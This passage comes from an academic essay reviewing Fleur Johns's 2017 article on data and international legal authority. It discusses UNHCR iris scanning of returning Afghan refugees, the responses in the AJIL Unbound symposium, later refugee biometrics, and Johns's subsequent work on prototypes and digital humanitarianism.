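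That claim is too strong for the Afghan scans. Someone whose scan produced a match lost a travel grant and some supplies, but the match didn't decide whether she was a refugee. The argument is more convincing about the missing right of reply. Guild points out that European law restricts automated decisions, but UNHCR notes in the 1994 guide that its legal immunity prevents states from forcing it to follow national data protection laws. A refugee at Takhta Baig who wanted to contest a match would therefore have depended on whatever procedure UNHCR chose to provide.

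Anne Alexander is more concerned with the staff. She thinks the scanners strip aid workers of skill and discretion, and she notices that the workers seem relieved to lose the responsibility for refusing soap and flour to desperate people. She finds the story of the woman with eight applications chilling. UNHCR reported that the woman was grateful for the technology and hoped it would make her husband give up. Johns and Alexander both note that a computer's refusal is unlikely to protect a woman from a violent partner. UNHCR had stressed in its 1994 guide that registration should help staff find vulnerable women, but in this case staff apparently found one and sent her away.

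Alexander also doubts that headquarters can control everything through machines. Power cuts and bad connections can make a scanner useless, and staff in remote places will still need to negotiate and improvise. This is a sensible correction to Johns, but it doesn't help someone whom a working scanner has flagged, because the official there still can't overrule the match.

### UNHCR's case for the scans

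UNHCR had good reason to prevent duplicate claims, because its money was limited and other people needed the same aid. It said its earlier checks had already saved more than $8 million in travel grants alone. It expected the scans to cost about $2 a person, so 202,000 scans would cost about $400,000, or $400 for each of the 1,000 repeat applicants detected. The travel grant was at most $30, so detection alone didn't cover the programme's cost unless the food and supplies were worth several hundred dollars per person.

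The financial case therefore depends on deterrence. IRIN (2003), a UN humanitarian news service, reported UNHCR's claim that the scans had almost eliminated repeat applications. A fall in the share of people stopped is some evidence for this. In the trial's first three months, the system stopped some 200 of about 15,000 people, or 1.3 percent, according to Government Technology. By October 2003 the share for the whole programme was about 0.5 percent. But far fewer people were returning by then, and the earlier totals are hard to compare. Of the 73,000 families that UNHCR turned away in 2002, staff had identified only about 22,000 as repeat applicants.

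The scans were probably also fairer than relying on memory, since an official may remember some faces better than others or be swayed by dislike. But a reliable match doesn't explain why somebody came back. A UN spokeswoman told Government Technology that people came back mostly out of desperation, because they were returning to villages likely to be in ruins. With about 1,000 matches in a year, UNHCR had only a few cases a day across all its centres. It could easily have interviewed each person properly and let a senior official overturn the result. This would have kept nearly all the benefits of the scans and answered much of Guild's objection.

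### From anonymous codes to linked records

UNHCR never used the anonymous Afghan system elsewhere. Jacobsen and Steinacker report that its later systems link iris images to individuals. In 2015 UNHCR launched its Biometric Identity Management System. Radical Urban Lab (2022), a research group at the University of St Andrews, describes this system as part of a wider move to make biometrics integral to registration.

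The scans have taken on a larger role in Jordan. Chicago Policy Review's *Rethinking the Use of Biometric Systems for Refugee Management* (2016) reports that 630,000 Syrian refugees there had registered for an iris-based aid programme by January 2016, and that it gave them quicker access to money and had caused no major problems. Madianou (2019), in *The biometric assemblage*, describes a refugee who pays for groceries by looking into a scanner. The shop checks his iris against UNHCR's database, which releases a payment from the World Food Programme. A mistake in this system could leave a family unable to buy food that day, whereas at Takhta Baig it could deny someone a single package.

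Linked records make such mistakes easier to correct, because staff can look up whose record the system matched to the scan. They are also much more useful to other people. Sullivan asks where the data goes next and with whom UNHCR shares it. He argues that counterterrorism, as well as efficiency, is driving the spread of biometrics, since aid organisations must avoid indirectly funding terrorists. That creates pressure to make refugee records compatible with security databases, and Pakistan and Afghanistan have some of the world's largest national biometric databases.

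*Machine Readable Refugees*, in the London Review of Books, reports that UNHCR shares biometric data with the US Department of Homeland Security when it refers refugees for resettlement in the United States. Refugees who want to resettle there may well accept this, but they are not in a strong position to refuse. Even the anonymous codes for Afghan refugees were less safe than UNHCR suggested, because anyone with a compatible database of names and irises could have used it to identify the refugees.

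The 1994 guide already contained rules on sharing refugees' data. UNHCR would pass the data on only to help it carry out its mandate, and refugees had a right to a copy of anything it gave to third parties such as governments. These are good rules, but they leave UNHCR to decide what its mandate requires. The right to a copy also helps only refugees who know their data has been shared.

More recent guidance combines the older approach with a more standardised one. UNHCR's *Planning and Preparing Registration and Identity Management Systems* calls for written procedures for each step of every registration operation, to make the process predictable and reduce errors. This gives staff less freedom than the 1994 toolbox did, but a written procedure could also protect refugees if it named someone with the power to overturn a match. In *Emergency Registration*, published in January 2026, UNHCR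 tells staff to involve the refugee community and explain registration through various channels, and it emphasises data protection.

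## How the article was received and developed, 2017 to 2026

In August 2017, about three months after Johns's article went online, the journal's open-access companion, *AJIL Unbound*, published a symposium on it. Maks Del Mar, a legal theorist at Queen Mary University of London, wrote the introduction. The five responses came from Anne Alexander, the lawyers Gavin Sullivan and Elspeth Guild, the sociologist Grégoire Mallard, and Keith Culver, a legal philosopher who teaches management. Guild and Alexander wrote mostly about the people who use the new systems or have to submit to them. The other three wrote more about Johns's theory and method.

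Del Mar compares Johns to the historian Lauren Benton, who finds law in chronicles of imperial voyages and the letters of mid-ranking officials. Johns's task is harder because Benton usually writes about conflicts, in which people tend to say what they want and who is stopping them. Johns writes about routines, and people doing routine work at a computer don't point out when power shifts.

Johns doesn't appear to have published a reply. The journal's page for *Data, Detection, and the Redistribution of the Sensible in International Law* lists the six symposium pieces and nothing by her. But she anticipates some of the objections in her footnotes, and her later work helps answer others.

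### Can two snapshots support a global claim?

Sullivan admires most of what Johns does. Johns starts from everyday practices and treats an institution's authority as something those practices produce, whereas lawyers often explain changes in international law by pointing to new rules or powerful institutions. Sullivan links this approach to actor-network theory, a school of sociology that counts anything with an effect as an actor, including objects. On this view, a field guide or an iris database helps make international law, along with the officials who use it.

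His main objection also comes from actor-network theory, whose scholars try to follow every link between small practices and large effects. Johns's "meso-level" description skips many of these links, so Sullivan finds her claims about global inequality "more difficult to sustain through brief 'snapshots'". For example, Johns suggests that biometrics moved UNHCR from data about populations towards registering individuals. But donors like biometrics partly because they provide "more accurate population data". Someone must be turning the individual scans into totals, and Sullivan wants to know how this happens and what it allows donors to do. The answer could matter a great deal, because if the totals determine a camp's budget, the scanners affect even refugees who never set off an alarm.

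Johns has a partial answer in footnote 36, where she locates the inequality in "the distribution of sense-making capacity". She doesn't need to trace a camp's budget to show that a refugee had no way to dispute a match. But she also says there that this inequality is fundamental to how the international legal field operates, and two cases can't establish that.

In the 2026 interview, Du and Johns discuss whether a case study has to be representative. Johns says she uses cases as a common lawyer does, to think through a large question in a particular situation rather than to test a hypothesis. This justifies close description well, but it supports less well her prediction about what automation may do to international law as a whole. A single court case can matter a great deal because later courts have to follow it, but no other agency has to follow what UNHCR did at Takhta Baig.

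Sullivan also notices that Johns sometimes writes as if big data marks a break in international authority, and sometimes as if it extends older ways of governing. He calls this a "productive friction", which seems generous, because the two views suggest different responses. Lawyers may need new concepts if there has been a break, but otherwise they can probably adapt their existing ways of challenging statistics and expert evidence. Johns's own cases mostly support the second view, since inspectors already used statistics and UNHCR officials already compared faces.

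### Why Rancière and not Foucault?

Mallard thinks Johns is pursuing a question that Michel Foucault had already asked, about how techniques for controlling people fit with a legal order that promises them freedom. Foucault described "disciplines", which control bodies through close supervision, and "governmentality", which manages whole populations through tools such as statistics and ratings. He concluded that these techniques undermine the legal order, because they expose what ordinary people do and hide what governments do.

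Mallard thinks Johns would have asked more directly whether monitoring subverts the rules it is meant to enforce if she had started from Foucault. He finds her too hopeful and, as in his nuclear history, expects states to deceive the organisations to which they delegate authority. He attributes some of this disagreement to training, saying that legal scholars are good at finding order while social scientists always look for subversion.

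He is right that Foucault's ideas can explain much of this, and they explain well how UNHCR came to photograph refugees' eyes and sort people by the results. But Rancière also asks whose words other people treat as an argument. The scanner at Takhta Baig made Amena visible and also made her word count for less. Johns's point about sense-making capacity depends on that second effect, so her choice of Rancière seems defensible.

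Still, Rancière doesn't seem to have become central to Johns's thinking. When Du asks about her theoretical heroes, Johns names Foucault first, then Walter Benjamin, Roland Barthes, Gayatri Spivak and Karl Marx. She says there are many others but doesn't mention Rancière.

Mallard also isn't convinced that Johns's subject is broader than that of the literature on indicators, because counting nuclear material is an essential part of the IAEA's work. Johns never excluded counting, so this doesn't quite refute her, but it suggests that she has less reason to keep her distance from scholars who study counting.

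Sullivan agrees with Mallard here and has evidence from his own research on security lists. Officials often use conventional watchlists of known suspects together with algorithms that look for unknown ones, so the older and newer techniques belong to the same system. Scholars of indicators have also shown how measurements help create the categories they are meant to describe. Researchers could usefully ask whether the label "industrial area" in satellite software does the same. Johns cites much of this scholarship in her notes, and her argument would lose little if she treated it as support.

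### Does international law need a common picture of the world?

Culver objects to Johns's claim that the authority of international law depends on a shared stock of facts. He comes from analytical jurisprudence, the branch of legal philosophy that tries to say what law is without judging whether it is good. In the field's best-known modern work, *The Concept of Law* (1961), H.L.A. Hart held that a legal system rests on a "rule of recognition", a practice shared by officials that settles which rules count as valid law. Hart thought international law existed but had not yet become such a system.

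Culver and his co-author Michael Giudice regard a unified legal system as an ideal that even states achieve only partly. They also think officials matter less to the existence of law than Hart supposed, which fits with Johns's interest in low-level staff. Culver argues that if international law isn't a single system, it has less need of a single global sensorium. People mostly encounter its claims in particular places, and each place could have its own shared facts and ways of interpreting them.

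Culver's examples include Greater London and Greater Paris, which has joined Paris with 130 other municipalities since January 2016. A city could use algorithms on large datasets while people continue to look at things for themselves. This would be a smaller task than maintaining facts for the whole world, and cities could compare their results. Culver admits that automation could disrupt a regional sensorium as easily as a global one. He says he wants to add regional work to the global project, not abandon it.

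This correction is useful for some subjects, such as air pollution or housing, but much less so for the two that Johns chose. Governments on several continents need to agree on roughly how much enriched uranium Iran has, and separate regional accounts would be least useful when those governments disagree. An Afghan family crossing the border from Pakistan depends on records that UNHCR controls from Geneva and foreign donors fund. Unlike residents of Paris, who can vote against the politicians who run their city's databases, refugees have no vote over who runs UNHCR.

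Johns has since moved somewhat closer to Culver's view. In the 2026 interview she finds hope in pilot projects in Amsterdam and Barcelona that pool residents' data in open repositories, so that the benefits return to the city. She also mentions Māori communities that are building their own datasets and language models. But she warns that a small Pacific island state has much less bargaining power over the digital economy than the United States, China or India, and that a city in such a state has even less.

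Del Mar ends his introduction with questions for further research. He asks how far language shapes what people sense, and who counts as an official when software designers and clerks make important decisions. He also asks what happens to law's authority when it becomes remote from human emotion, and why technology dazzles people. His most promising suggestion is to compare iris scans and satellite images with colonial census tables. Colonial officials also sorted people into categories those people had little power to dispute, so the comparison might settle some of the argument about novelty.

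### From sensing to prototypes

The Institute for International Law and Justice at New York University invited Johns to speak about the article at a colloquium called "International Law of Google" on 10 April 2018 (IILJ 2018). Her next major step was *From Planning to Prototypes* (Johns 2019), which starts from the political scientist James C. Scott's work on how states use maps, censuses and plans to make societies "legible", or simple enough to govern from a distance.

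Johns argues that this style of government has changed and that legibility is no longer "a precondition for action." States and international agencies still make plans, but they also borrow the business method of releasing a rough early version of a product and learning from what happens.

This complicates the 2017 article's account. An inspector or camp official establishes some facts and then decides what to do, while an agency that works with prototypes acts partly to find out the facts. If it launches a food voucher app in one district and discovers that few older people use it, it can improve the app more quickly than it could change a five-year plan. But the older people have already gone without vouchers, and if they complain, officials can tell them that it was only a trial.

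*Tech-based Prototypes in Climate Governance* (2022) applies the 2019 argument to climate technology. It takes up Johns's observation that people who build prototypes have adopted the appeals to local context and the grassroots that opponents of grand plans used to make.

In 2021 Johns gave the annual Kirby Lecture in international law at the Australian National University, asking what digital technology does to the state. Under the Montevideo Convention of 1933, a state needs a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to deal with other states. Digital systems change how governments show that they meet these criteria. Johns rewrote the lecture as a chapter of her book *#Help: Digital Humanitarianism and the Remaking of International Order* (2023), which examines the dashboards, apps and other interfaces that agencies use in disasters.

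Companies have a larger role in this later work. Johns tells Du that a government may now have to ask a company for data on its own territory and people, so that part of governing becomes a purchase. She also discusses how Palantir, a data analysis company, reconfigured the basket of food that the World Food Programme distributes. She expects that Palantir was told to preserve the basket's nutritional value, but worries that a contractor will treat the basket as a problem of quantities and costs, with little reason to ask how people came to need food. She is probably right, although those people also benefit if the same budget feeds more of them.

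### Data flows, and the digital and the analogue

Johns explains to Du why she came to prefer data flows to algorithms as a starting point. An algorithm learns from data, so she wants to know where the data comes from, which way it moves and who is entitled to it. This approach suits Sullivan's questions about UNHCR, because studying the agency's matching software might not reveal which governments receive refugees' records.

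She also organises her recent work around the difference between analogue and digital, which she takes from writers such as Anthony Wilden, a communication theorist of the 1970s. Analogue devices represent things by continuous variation, as a mercury thermometer does, while digital ones use separate values. Johns stresses that the difference lies in how people build machines as well as in how they think.

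The Afghan programme can illustrate the contrast between analogue and digital, though Johns doesn't use it this way in the interview. An official may find a face slightly familiar, become less sure after a short conversation, and let the person through. The scanner applies a threshold to the likeness between two eye scans and gives only a match or no match, so the official and the refugee have nothing in between to discuss. Institutions usually mix the two, as UNHCR did. Johns also describes them as entangled and warns that the contrast doesn't explain everything.

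Johns also rejects two kinds of determinism more explicitly than before, the idea that digital technology must lead to ever more inequality and the idea that it will make everyone freer. This clarification is helpful because Culver read the 2017 article as raising an alarm. But it also makes Johns's position harder to test, since almost any outcome is compatible with that position.

Johns is now dean of Sydney Law School and expects to do much less research for about five years, so others may do much of the work on these questions.

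### What other international lawyers have used

The publisher's page for the 2017 article lists 27 works that cite it, though a citation can be just a passing mention. Van Den Meerssche (2021) makes more substantial use of the article in *Virtual Borders*, a working paper later published in the *European Journal of International Law*. He studies iBorderCtrl and Tresspass, two pilot projects for automated risk assessment at Europe's borders.

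One of his examples is Eyal Weizman, who directs the research group Forensic Architecture. In February 2020 Weizman learned that the United States had revoked his permission to travel there without a visa. An officer at the US embassy in London said an algorithm had identified him as a security threat, and asked him for details of his travels and contacts that might help explain the result. He refused. Amena could at least know that her alarm indicated an earlier scan, but Weizman could not tell which journey, acquaintance or combination of them had led the algorithm to flag him.

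Van Den Meerssche calls the resulting unfairness "associative inequality". Suppose a program groups travellers by route, booking time and method of payment, and gives one group a high risk score. Its members may share no race, religion or nationality, and none of them knows that the group exists. Discrimination law generally protects people who suffer because of specific characteristics, so these travellers would struggle to bring a claim. New data may also have dissolved the group by the following month.

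He starts partly from Johns's 2017 article, which he cites for the view that lawyers should look at how technology distributes power and opportunity. He also cites it on how data systems break up the individual, and for the ideal he thinks is now in danger, that international law is "about all, by all and for all". But he owes more to a 2020 article by Johns and the sociologist Marion Fourcade. He takes from it his distinction between grouping people and ranking them, and the argument that machine learning can create new social divisions.

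The borders he studies are a better example of Johns's worry about big data than the Afghan scans, because the border software looks for patterns that nobody specified. His evidence is also limited, since it comes largely from pilot projects and strategy papers, which show what agencies hoped to build. He also goes too far in doubting that transparency and accountability can work for such systems. A border agency could publish how often its software wrongly flags travellers, even if nobody can explain each score. It could also refuse to use models that its staff can't interpret.

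By contrast, Gordon, Mignot-Mahdavi and Van Den Meerssche (2023), in *The Critical Subject and the Subject of Critique in International Law*, cite the 2017 article only once, in a footnote, and their argument does not depend on it. The footnote accompanies their claim that states increasingly treat people as temporary clusters of data points at borders, in counterterrorism and in drone warfare. For "sensory power", a phrase that sounds very much like Johns, they cite Engin Isin and Evelyn Ruppert instead.

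Both of these later works cite page 96 of Johns's article for the claim that data systems dissolve the individual. Sullivan had cited the same page for her suggestion that UNHCR was moving towards more individual registration. Both readings, though seemingly contradictory, fit the anonymous Afghan system, which could single out a person without any other information about them.
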